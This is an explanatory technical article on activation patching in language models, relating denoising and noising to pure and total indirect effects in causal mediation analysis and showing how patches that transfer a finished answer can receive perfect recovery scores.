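# When activation patching transfers the answer instead of the computation

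## What activation patching does, and the different readings of a positive result

Activation patching is a method for studying how a neural network arrives at its output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves part of its internal state, then runs it on another input and overwrites the corresponding part with the saved copy. If the output changes, the copied state has a causal influence on it. The method is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms a person can follow. The method and its close variants are also called interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), researchers use it to locate factual associations in language models, analyse how bias passes through them, and trace circuits, the groups of components that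 together produce a behaviour.

It is less clear what a changed output means, because different kinds of copied information can cause it. The copied state may have contained a step in a calculation, which the rest of the network then finished. It may equally have contained the final answer, or just copies of the numbers in the question.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which can be words, pieces of words or numbers. Models divide text differently; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers* (32 in Meta's Llama-3-8B).

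At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from it and adds its result, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and keeps what one layer writes until another layer deletes it. The residual stream at a late layer can therefore contain an input, an intermediate result and the answer together.

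A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel, which move information between positions. To update a position, a head reads from the residual stream only at that position and earlier ones, then writes the result to the residual stream there. The other part is a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

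### The procedure

A patching experiment needs two prompts that lead to different outputs and three runs of the model. Here is how it works with the landmarks that many introductions use.

1. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and saves the internal states. This is the donor run.
2. The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". This is the recipient run.
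3. The researcher repeats the recipient run, replaces the state at one chosen place with the donor's, lets the later layers run as usual and records the output.

Papers also call the two prompts source and destination, or clean and corrupted. The *site* is where the replacement happens. It can be the residual stream at one layer and token, the output of one MLP or attention head, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys these options and their trade-offs. In the third run, later layers receive the donor's state at the site and the recipient's own values by every other route. Those other routes are the *bypass*. Researchers usually repeat the experiment across many layers and positions and plot the effects.

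The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare three donors for the Colosseum prompt. A donor about the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, an Italian version of the same sentence traces how it handles the language, and a prompt that asks for the country instead of the city traces which attribute it looks up. The experiment can't detect how the model processes anything that both prompts share. Results also depend on how the researcher makes the contrasting prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that in factual recall on GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject's tokens gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping in another subject. They recommend the swap because noise can push the model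 into states that ordinary text never produces.

Patching also has a direction. In *denoising*, the state comes from the prompt whose behaviour needs explaining and goes into a contrasting prompt, and the researcher looks for the behaviour to appear. *Noising* is the reverse: a state from the contrasting prompt goes into the run that shows the behaviour, and the researcher looks for the behaviour to break. Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two often disagree. Suppose a behaviour requires components A and B together. Denoising A alone achieves nothing, since B remains in its contrasting state, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B alone would do, the pattern reverses. (Mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics, gives both effects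 exact definitions.)

Their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows another difference between noising and denoising. One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Patching the neuron alone restores the whole behaviour because its value in the donor run already reflects the head's output, just as the value at any late site reflects the computation that feeds into it.

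To measure the size of an effect, many researchers use the *logit difference* (LD), here the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the recipient's answer. They usually rescale it:

recovery = (LD in the patched run − LD in the recipient run) / (LD in the donor run − LD in the recipient run)

A recovery of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a recovery of 1 means it moved the difference all the way to the donor run's value. If the logit difference is −4 in the recipient run, +4 in the donor run and +2 after the patch, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's cancels the effect of any component that raises both equally. Because layers add their results to the residual stream, their contributions to the logit difference are also roughly additive.

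A known weakness of this measure is that a patch can score a partial recovery just by removing the model's preference for either answer. That brings the logit difference to 0, which is a recovery of 0.5 in the example just given. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also checking the logits of the individual answers. In *Test, then Route*, a study of how models follow "if … then … else" rules, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) count a changed answer only when the two candidate answers together keep at least 30 per cent of the probability.

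### An example: (a + b) · c

Suppose a model correctly answers prompts of the form "(a + b) · c =". The recipient prompt has the numbers 2, 3 and 4, so the sum is 5 and the answer is 20. The donor prompt has 1, 6 and 3, so the sum is 7 and the answer is 21. A researcher copies the last token's residual stream at some middle layer from the donor run into the recipient run. The expected output depends on what the copied state contains and what the later layers use from it. The rest of the information comes from the recipient run's unpatched activations.

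| What the later layers use from the site | What the patched run amounts to | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2 + 3) · 4 | 20 |
| The donor's answer | 21, read out directly | 21 |
| The donor's sum | 7 · 4 | 28 |
| The donor's c alone | 5 · 3 | 15 |
| All three donor inputs | (1 + 6) · 3 | 21 |

If the donor prompt had been (2 + 5) · 4, which changes only one number, its answer would have been 28, and transferring the answer, the sum or just the 5 would have produced the same output. Changing one thing at a time is a good way to find which sites respond to that thing, but here it hides the difference between an intermediate value and the answer. The choice of metric can also hide this difference, because a logit difference between 20 and 21 doesn't include the logit for 28. The researcher therefore has to look at what the model actually outputs.

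Even with well-chosen numbers, two rows of the table end in 21. The state may have held the answer or everything the later layers needed to work it out again. (The sum and c would also be enough, since 7 · 3 = 21.) *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) provides a real case. Llama-3-8B added numbers of up to three digits, and Yan counted how often a patch made the model output the donor's sum exactly. Copying the last token's state did this 0 per cent of the time up to layer 16 and 100 per cent from layer 17 on. Copying the states at all the *other* positions did it about 99 per cent of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards. In the earliest layers, those other positions can hardly contain more than the numbers to be added, so the patched model must have done the addition again, even though the score is nearly the same as for the late last-token patch.

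Yan also switched off attention from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent or better when this began at layer 18, but collapsed when it began at layer 17. Together, the results show by which layer the last position has received everything it needs. They don't show whether the model has finished adding by then or the MLPs at that position still have adding to do.

The limiting case is a patch that replaces a layer's whole state at every position. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, such patches recovered about 100 per cent of the effect at every layer. This is expected, because no path bypasses the patch, so everything after it repeats the donor run.

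An output of 28 is more informative, since neither prompt has that answer. The model multiplied the donor's sum, 7, by the recipient's 4, so the patched state did not just contain a finished answer. But it may not have contained the 7 either. It could have held the donor's 1 and 6, which a later layer added before multiplying by 4. Even if the state did hold the sum, the addition may have happened elsewhere. The model could have added the two numbers at the position of b, where both are already available, and an attention head could have copied the result to the last token.

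Real models also produce mixed outputs like this. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays and copied the last token's residual stream at layer 15 from a donor prompt to a recipient prompt. With a donor like "two days after Monday" (Wednesday) and a recipient like "five days after Thursday" (Tuesday), the patched model answered Saturday, which is Thursday plus two, 81 per cent of the time. This matches the row for c alone, because the donor's number of days had reached the last token but its weekday had not. From about layer 18, the patch transferred the donor's whole answer. Feucht and colleagues consider whether the model computes the answer at the last token or copies it there, and they favour computation because the inputs seem to arrive at that position one after the other. They infer this order from patches at different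 layers, since a single patch could not show it.

### Information, steps and algorithms

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from patching: where in the network a piece of information is, where the network carries out a step of the computation, and what algorithm it follows. A patching result can be good evidence for one of these conclusions but poor evidence for the others.

The claim about information stays closest to the experiment. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), presents a patch as a test of whether a state carries the information that the other run lost, and recommends interpreting the result locally. Lincroft and colleagues give the usual reading of a null result, that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but this can be wrong. When two components must act together, denoising only one of them changes nothing, even though it carries relevant information.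 A positive result shows only that the site carried something that made the difference, which in the arithmetic example could be a sum or a pair of operands.

Claims about where a step happens are more ambitious, and they are common. Zhang and Nanda describe localization, or identifying the components responsible for particular functions, as a basic goal of the field, and Thavarasa and Sukumar write that they "localize computation" with patching. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) made a claim of this kind in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, the first study to apply the method to arithmetic in language models. They patched the outputs of single attention and MLP blocks, mainly in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. At the last token they found strong effects for attention in layers 11 to 18 and for MLPs around layer 20. They interpret this to mean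 that attention brings the operands to the last token and the MLPs there produce the result. The main patching experiment could not have supported this interpretation alone, and they added a second one with donors that share the recipient's answer.

Their choice to patch the MLP output gives better evidence about where the computation happens than patching the residual stream would, because the MLP output contains only what that MLP wrote, while the residual stream contains everything written up to that point. The evidence is still not conclusive, because an MLP can re-encode or amplify a value that an earlier layer computed. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes the places where information becomes causally effective during a run, which activation patching finds, from the parameters that are the source of that information.

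A claim about the algorithm requires still more evidence. Mueller and colleagues essentially equate an algorithm with a complete causal graph that explains how a model will generalise. Some patching studies aim at conclusions of this kind. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) uses patching on multi-step arithmetic problems as part of its evidence that a model computes the result of each step and then uses it in the next.

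The output 28 in the example fits a step-by-step algorithm that adds first and then multiplies, but it also fits one that multiplies out the bracket and computes a·c + b·c. If the site carried the donor's 1 and 6 in a model of the second kind, and the recipient's 4 came through the bypass, the patched run would compute 1·4 + 6·4 = 28 without ever representing the number 7.

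## Controlled and natural effects, and which of them a patch measures

A patched run combines the state that one prompt produces at the patched site with the computation that bypasses the site on another prompt. Epidemiologists reason about similar combinations when they ask how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*. Mediation analysis defines that amount in several ways, which agree in simple linear systems but not in general. Denoising and noising measure it under two different definitions.

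### Potential outcomes

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug is the exposure, aspirin is the mediator M and recovery is the outcome Y. If a stands for taking the drug and a' for not taking it, *potential outcomes* describe what would happen to a patient under various conditions:

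- Y(a) is the outcome if the patient takes the drug and then uses aspirin as they normally would. M(a) is the amount of aspirin they would use.
- Y(a, m) is the outcome if the patient takes the drug and a doctor fixes the aspirin at the amount m.
- Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome if the patient takes the drug, but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.

Y(a, M(a')) is a *nested* potential outcome, because it has one hypothetical inside another. When the exposure is the same in both places, it reduces to the ordinary outcome, so Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a).

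Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug helps this patient only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, and recovery counts as 1 and continued illness as 0, the effects for this patient are as follows.

| Effect | Definition | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a') | 1 |
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(m) | Y(a, m) − Y(a', m) | 0 without aspirin, 1 with it |
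| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | 0 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 0 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 1 |
| Mediated interaction (INT) | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') | 1 |

A controlled direct effect compares drug and no drug at one fixed amount of aspirin. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) note in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* that each value of the mediator has its own controlled direct effect. The pure and total effects are *natural* effects, in which the mediator takes the value it would have had under one of the two exposures. Pure effects start from the untreated patient and add one change, while total effects start from the treated patient and remove one.

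Both pure effects are 0 for this patient because neither the drug nor the aspirin helps alone, yet the treatment works. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites a biological version from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then needs those proteins to attack the disease. The same pattern occurs when a behaviour requires two network components together, which is why denoising and noising give different results for them. If either component is enough on its own, the pure indirect effect is 1, the total indirect effect is 0 and the interaction is −1.

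The effects add up in three ways:

TE = PDE + TIE

TE = TDE + PIE

TE = PDE + PIE + INT

The first equation comes from adding and subtracting Y(a, M(a')) in the definition of the total effect, and the second from doing the same with Y(a', M(a)). The interaction is the part of the total effect that arises only when the mediator and the other routes change together. It belongs to neither route alone, so a two-part decomposition has to include it in either the indirect effect (TIE = PIE + INT) or the direct effect (TDE = PDE + INT). In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that mediated interaction can be clinically informative, though they say statistical analyses often treat it as a nuisance.

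These definitions go back to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2015) illustrates them with a trial that helps smokers quit. Quitting reduces both hypertension and heart attacks, and the researchers want to know how much of the reduction in heart attacks does not involve hypertension. The pure direct effect is the benefit of quitting if each person's blood pressure had stayed as it would have been with continued smoking. Older work on linear models did not need this distinction because the controlled and pure direct effects are equal in those models.

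### What denoising and noising measure

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out which effect each direction of patching measures. The prompt corresponds to the drug, and the state at the site to the aspirin. Here a is the prompt whose behaviour needs explaining, and a' is the contrasting prompt.

Denoising gives Y(a', M(a)), and the change from the unpatched run on a' is the pure indirect effect. Noising gives Y(a, M(a')), and the drop from the unpatched run on a is the total indirect effect. Noising therefore includes the interaction, which denoising leaves out.

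The arithmetic example shows how much the two effects can differ. The donor prompt, (1 + 6) · 3, is a, and the recipient prompt, (2 + 3) · 4, is a'. (Here a is a whole prompt, not the first number in (a + b) · c.) Suppose that the site holds only the sum, that the multiplier c reaches the later layers through the bypass, and that Y is the number the model outputs. Two unpatched and two patched runs cover all the combinations.

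| | Sum from a' (5) | Sum from a (7) |
|---|---|---|
| c from a' (4) | 20 | 28 |
| c from a (3) | 15 | 21 |

All the natural effects follow from these four numbers.

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 21 − 20 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect (denoising) | 28 − 20 | 8 |
| Total indirect effect (noising) | 21 − 15 | 6 |
| Pure direct effect | 15 − 20 | −5 |
| Total direct effect | 21 − 28 | −7 |
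| Interaction | 21 − 28 − 15 + 20 | −2 |

Replacing a sum of 5 with a sum of 7 adds 8 to the answer when the model multiplies by 4, and 6 when it multiplies by 3. The interaction is −2, the product of the change in the sum (+2) and the change in the multiplier c (−1).

If (2 + 3) · 4 were the prompt to explain, the patch that gave 28 would count as noising. Pearl's paper expresses this symmetry in a theorem, which states that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, the total effect is −5 − (−6) = 1.

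### Why the share mediated can be meaningless

Researchers often divide an indirect effect by the total effect and interpret the result as the proportion mediated. In the example, this proportion is 800 per cent with the pure indirect effect and 600 per cent with the total indirect effect, which leaves −700 or −500 per cent for the direct route. The larger sum raises the answer, the smaller multiplier lowers it, and the two nearly cancel. The total effect is therefore small and indicates little about the strength of either route.

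With (1 + 9) · 2 as the donor, both prompts have the answer 20, so the total effect is zero and the proportion is undefined. But denoising the sum would still change the output from 20 to 40. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* that mediation can exist without a significant total effect, although the traditional procedure began by testing for one.

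Changing the scale of the outcome doesn't solve the problem. If Y is the logarithm of the output, the multiplication becomes an addition, so the interaction disappears and both indirect effects equal log 1.4, but the proportion mediated is still about 690 per cent.

The recovery score used in patching studies is a proportion of this kind. With the logit difference as Y, it equals PIE/TE for denoising and TIE/TE for noising. Prompts with clearly different answers keep the denominator large, which avoids the most absurd values. But patching in the other direction may give a different score, and the scores of several sites can add up to far more than 1, so a recovery of 0.75 doesn't mean that three-quarters of the effect passes through the site and one-quarter goes around it.

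A site can score exactly 1 even if it only holds the finished answer and the later layers just read it out. In that case, denoising changes the output from 20 to 21 and noising changes it from 21 to 20. Both indirect effects equal the total effect, and the direct effects and the interaction are 0. By these measures the site mediates the effect perfectly, although the model has finished the calculation before the patch takes place.

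### Clamping a site to a constant

A researcher measures a controlled direct effect in a network by running both prompts with the site clamped to the same value and comparing the outputs. If the sum is clamped to 5, the outputs are 15 and 20, so the effect is −5. If it is clamped to 7, the outputs are 21 and 28, so the effect is −7.

These equal the pure and total direct effects because 5 and 7 are the sums that the two prompts produce. For a single pair of prompts, each natural direct effect is a controlled direct effect at a particular value. The difference matters when a researcher averages over many pairs, because a controlled effect uses one constant for all of them, while a natural effect uses each pair's own value.

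Ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or an average, is also a form of clamping. Ablating a site on one prompt measures Y(a) − Y(a, m), the change in that prompt's output when the site has the value m instead of its usual one. A controlled direct effect requires ablating the site on both prompts and comparing the results. In the example, setting the sum to 0 makes both answers 0, so the controlled direct effect is also 0, even though c has a direct route to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that mean ablation inserts a state that no input produces, so it defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction.

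Kisbu-Sakarya, MacKinnon and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, allow the controlled direct effect to be subtracted from the total effect to get a controlled indirect effect only on the assumption that the exposure and the mediator do not interact. In the example, the remainder is 1 + m, where m is the value of the clamped sum. It is 1 with the sum at 0, 6 with it at 5, 8 with it at 7 and 11 with it at 10.

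Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there are no controlled indirect effects, and Pearl explains why. Holding the mediator constant blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct one. Isolating the indirect route in the same way would require holding constant a variable on the direct route, but a direct route by definition contains no such variable.

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition shows where the remainder comes from. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives it in a form that works for a mediator with any number of values:

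TE = CDE(m) + INTref(m) + INT + PIE

The new term, INTref(m), is the *reference interaction*. It is the change in the direct effect when the mediator moves from m to M(a'), the mediator's value under the contrasting exposure a'.

| Sum clamped at | CDE | Reference interaction | Mediated interaction | PIE | TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −2 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | −7 | 2 | −2 | 8 | 1 |

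The choice of constant determines how the pure direct effect of −5 is split between the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction. It doesn't affect the mediated interaction or the pure indirect effect. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect therefore leaves the pure indirect effect and both interactions, including the reference interaction, which depends on the arbitrary constant.

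### Natural effects in language models

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought natural effects into research on language models. Zhao and Hastie had earlier applied mediation analysis to simpler models, using only total and controlled direct effects. Vig and colleagues considered natural effects crucial for studying what individual components do.

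They studied gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2, using single neurons and attention heads as mediators. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. They expressed the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

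They measured an indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and giving one component the value it has with "man". They measured a direct effect by changing the prompt to "man" and keeping the component at its "nurse" value. If "man" is a and "nurse" is a', these are the pure indirect and pure direct effects, and a denoising patch measures the indirect one.

Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. Since TE = PDE + PIE + INT, the interaction must have been small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the 2020 framework also assumed no interaction, and they explain that the assumption held up because the prompts differed by a single word. The change altered both the components and their bypasses very little, and small changes in each produce little interaction. On this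 explanation, the additivity came largely from the choice of prompts, so researchers can't assume it when their prompts are less similar.

### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

The same term has different definitions in this literature. Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's pure direct effect and renamed it the natural direct effect. Pearl's *natural indirect effect* holds the exposure at its reference value a', so it is the pure indirect effect. Vig and colleagues use the term in this sense.

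VanderWeele's convention instead holds the exposure at a, so the natural indirect effect is the total indirect effect. This usage is widespread in epidemiology, including in Burgess, Daniel and colleagues (2014), *Network Mendelian randomization*, and the glossary in Pearce, Hope and colleagues (2025), *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points*. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also follow it, on the grounds that noising is the more common procedure. They cite Pearl when formally defining the total version, but say in a footnote that Pearl himself defined the pure one.

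In the arithmetic example, then, one paper could report a natural indirect effect of 8 and another 6 from the same four runs. The terms "pure" and "total" are clearer. When a paper uses only the abbreviation NIE, readers can tell which effect it means by checking which prompt supplied the bypass. The effect is pure if it was the contrasting prompt and total if it was the prompt to be explained.

### The dispute over natural effects

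Epidemiologists have long disagreed about whether natural effects are worth estimating. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, argue that they are of little use for public health. Their example is hormone replacement therapy. Women on the therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so doctors find more of their breast cancers. A natural indirect effect would measure how many of the extra diagnoses come from the extra screening. But it requires women who are not on the therapy to receive exactly the screening each would have had on it. No health authority could arrange this, because nobody knows what that screening would have been. An authority could offer everyone the same screening, and a controlled direct effect measures the difference in diagnoses that would then remain.

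Naimi and colleagues call the problem one of logically incompatible states, since the same woman cannot be both on the therapy and off it. Estimates of natural effects therefore rest on cross-world independence, an assumption about how outcomes in one hypothetical world relate to mediators in another, which no randomised trial could test. Burgess and colleagues likewise say that an experiment that manipulates the exposure and the mediator separately can estimate a controlled direct effect, but no experiment can observe a natural one. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) takes a more conditional position, that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how to carry out the intervention in practice.

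Pearl replies that controlled and natural effects answer different questions, and calls controlled effects prescriptive and natural effects descriptive. Suppose the maker of the drug that causes headaches removes this side effect and wants to know whether the drug will still work. Patients would go back to the aspirin doses they took before, which differ from person to person. The natural direct effect answers the maker's question because it keeps those differences, whereas a controlled direct effect can't because it assigns every patient the same dose. Discrimination law raises a similar question when a court asks whether an employer would have treated the same applicant differently if only their sex had been different.

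Naimi and colleagues respond to examples like this one by arguing that anyone who explains in detail how to disable the route from drug to headache introduces a new variable that can be set to a value, so the natural effect becomes a controlled effect in a larger causal diagram. But as Richardson and Rotnitzky explain, controlled effects make sense only where there is a well-defined intervention on the mediator, and often there isn't one. The dispute remains open, and the glossary by Pearce and colleagues still records doubts about whether natural effects are relevant to policy.

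In a neural network the practical objection largely disappears. A person can't go through the same year twice, but a researcher can run a model on both prompts, as Vig and colleagues point out, and save every state along the way. Y(a, M(a')) is then the output of an actual run. Patching is also a complete description of how to carry out the intervention. (Whether cross-world independence and the related problem of the recanting witness disappear as well is a separate matter.)

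Most patching studies examine why the model gave different answers to two prompts and how much of that difference passed through a particular site. Natural effects fit this descriptive question, and only they provide an indirect effect.

A developer who plans to modify the model has a prescriptive question. If they permanently fixed the output of a biased attention head, the remaining difference between the "nurse" and "man" prompts would be a controlled direct effect, which a denoising score might not predict. In the arithmetic example, subtracting the pure indirect effect of 8 from the total effect of 1 gives −7, which is the right prediction only if the developer fixes the sum at 7.

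Neither kind of effect depends on what the mediator represents. The pure indirect effect is 8 whether the donor's state holds the sum or the two numbers the model has yet to add.

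## States that already hold the answer

In *answer transfer*, a patch changes the output because the copied state already contains the donor run's final answer, which the later layers only have to read out. If a is the donor prompt and a' the recipient prompt, then

Y(a', M(a)) = Y(a)

for every pair of prompts. The model gives the donor's answer whatever the rest of the recipient run contributes. This equation alone doesn't define answer transfer, because a state that holds all the donor's inputs also satisfies it if the later layers redo the calculation. The definition therefore needs a second condition, that the model has finished calculating by the time of the patch.

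### Why the answer gets a perfect score

The equation explains why such a site gets a perfect score with any pair of prompts. Substituting Y(a) for Y(a', M(a)) makes the pure indirect effect equal to the total effect. Exchanging the two prompts gives Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a'), so the total indirect effect also equals the total effect. The direct effects and the interaction are therefore zero. Controlled direct effects are zero too, because clamping the site to one answer makes the model give that answer on both prompts.

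Suppose the donor is (1 + 6) · 3 and the recipient is (2 + 3) · 4. Patching a site that holds the donor's answer should make the model output 21 on the recipient, while patching a site that holds only the donor's sum should make it output 7 · 4 = 28.

| Effect | Site holding the sum | Site holding the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 8 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | 6 | 1 |
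| Pure direct effect | −5 | 0 |
| Total direct effect | −7 | 0 |
| Interaction | −2 | 0 |

The right-hand column would be the same whether the model added and then multiplied, multiplied out the bracket, or looked up a memorised result. A site with a perfect mediation score can therefore be the one from which we learn least about the algorithm. The numbers for the sum look worse, but we can tell from them that the model still had to multiply at that point.

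He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, demonstrated the problem in small language models whose inner workings they could control. These models consist of modules that exchange messages. To answer a question such as "Where is the football?", one module sends a message to another, which gives the answer. The message can contain either the football's location or the name of the person who has it. If it contains the name, the receiver looks up that person's location in its own records.

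He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. For one, they scrambled the receiver's records during training, so that only the sender could work out the answer. Both models got at least 511 of 512 test questions right, and both failed without the message channel. When the donor's message was patched in the standard way, both gave the donor's answer every time. He and Wu could tell the models apart only by using donors for which a message containing the finished answer would produce a different output from one containing a name to look up. With these donors, the model trained on scrambled records gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the donor's message with its own records in all 512.

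Medicine has mediators of this kind. Human papillomavirus causes nearly all cervical cancers, which develop from precancerous lesions. An analysis with advanced lesions as the mediator would attribute nearly all of the infection's effect to them. The lesions are a real cause, since removing them prevents the cancer, and they are useful for screening. But they are an early stage of the disease, so knowing that they mediate the effect doesn't explain how the virus turns healthy cells into cancerous ones. Viral proteins that disable a cell's defences against tumours act earlier and explain more of that process.

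The architecture alone guarantees full mediation at some sites, as with the whole-layer patches in TabPFN. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), replacing the recipient's entire residual stream reproduced the donor's output exactly at every layer of two small language models. Replacing only the last token's final vector likewise reproduces the donor's next-token prediction.

In layers further from the output, only experiments can show where answer transfer begins. In the weekday experiments of Feucht and colleagues, it began around layer 18. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studied models that process both images and text, found that one token held a pointer to the answer in layers 23 to 29. Patching that token from layer 30 on transferred the donor's answer letter.

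Answer transfer can also confound tests of whether a patch carries other information. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) tested whether a patch could carry a hidden variable from one prompt to another, so that the model would apply it to the new input. From layer 51, the patch produced the donor's answer without carrying the variable. In 8 of 60 prompt pairs, the output that would have indicated success was the same as the donor's answer, so those pairs could not distinguish variable transfer from answer transfer.

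### Donors with the same answer

One way to detect answer transfer is to choose a donor with different numbers but the same answer as the recipient. For (2 + 3) · 4, a suitable donor is (1 + 9) · 2, which has a sum of 10 and an answer of 20. The table shows what the patched model would output with this donor and with the earlier one, whose answer is 21.

| What the later layers use from the site | Donor (1 + 6) · 3 | Donor (1 + 9) · 2 |
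|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 does not appear; output 20 | 20 |
| The donor's answer | 21 | 20 |
| The donor's sum | 28 | 40 |
| The donor's c alone | 15 | 10 |
| The donor's sum and c | 21 | 20 |
| All three donor inputs | 21 | 20 |

If the same-answer donor changes the output to 40 or 10, the site held something other than the answer, and the later layers used it. If the output stays at 20, the later layers may not use the site at all. Patching from a donor with a different answer can rule this out. But even if a donor whose answer is 21 changes the output to 21, the site may hold either the answer or everything needed to calculate it. A researcher has to intervene on the later layers to tell which.

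This design comes from the second experiment of Stolfo and colleagues on GPT-J. They first patched between arithmetic questions with different results, then between questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. They expected components that carry the operands to have an effect in both settings, and components that carry the result to have an effect only in the first.

When the two prompts had different results, the MLPs with the largest effect at the last token were in layers 19 and 20. When the results were equal, their effect fell sharply, and the largest effects came from layers 14 to 18. Among the attention layers, layer 13 contributed most in both settings. Stolfo and colleagues also calculated the share of the total MLP effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from the last token in the upper half of the network. With equal results, this share fell from 40.2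 to 4.4 per cent in GPT-J and from 33–44 per cent to 5–8 per cent in three other models.

The raw effects in the two settings are not on the same scale, however. The measure averages two relative changes, the rise in the probability of the donor's answer and the fall in that of the recipient's. When both prompts have the same answer, the two changes largely cancel. If P is the probability of that answer before the patch and P* its probability afterwards, the measure reduces to

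(P* − P)² / (2 · P · P*)

Suppose a patch halves the probability of the recipient's answer from 0.8 to 0.4. The measured effect is 0.25 if the donor and recipient prompts have the same result, but 20 if their results differ and the probability of the donor's answer rises from 0.01 to 0.4. A large part of the fall in measured effect when the results are equal could therefore come from the formula. Comparisons within each setting provide stronger evidence. They show that the most influential MLPs are in different layers in the two settings, while the most influential attention layer is the same.

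These findings support the claim that the MLPs around layer 19 contribute information about the result, but MLPs that only amplify a result that has already been computed would produce the same pattern.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used similar controls to test whether attention heads carry an operation from one prompt to another. One head in Qwen2.5-7B seemed a good candidate because removing it along with four others damaged the model's answers to questions about adding and subtracting times, and restoring its state at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from its removal. Copying its state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209, but a donor prompt with the same operation as the recipient raised it by 1.338. The head therefore transferred something about the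 general context. Without the same-operation comparison, the increase of 1.209 would have looked like evidence that the head transferred addition.

Quirke's work also shows how little a null result can prove. For prompts of the form (a ± b) · c, Quirke found a direction in Qwen's activations that distinguished addition from subtraction, and added it during generation to try to make the model switch operations. The model never switched in 32 trials in either direction, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. This rules out a large effect from adding that direction at that layer, but the model may still represent the operation elsewhere, or in a form that differs from prompt to prompt.

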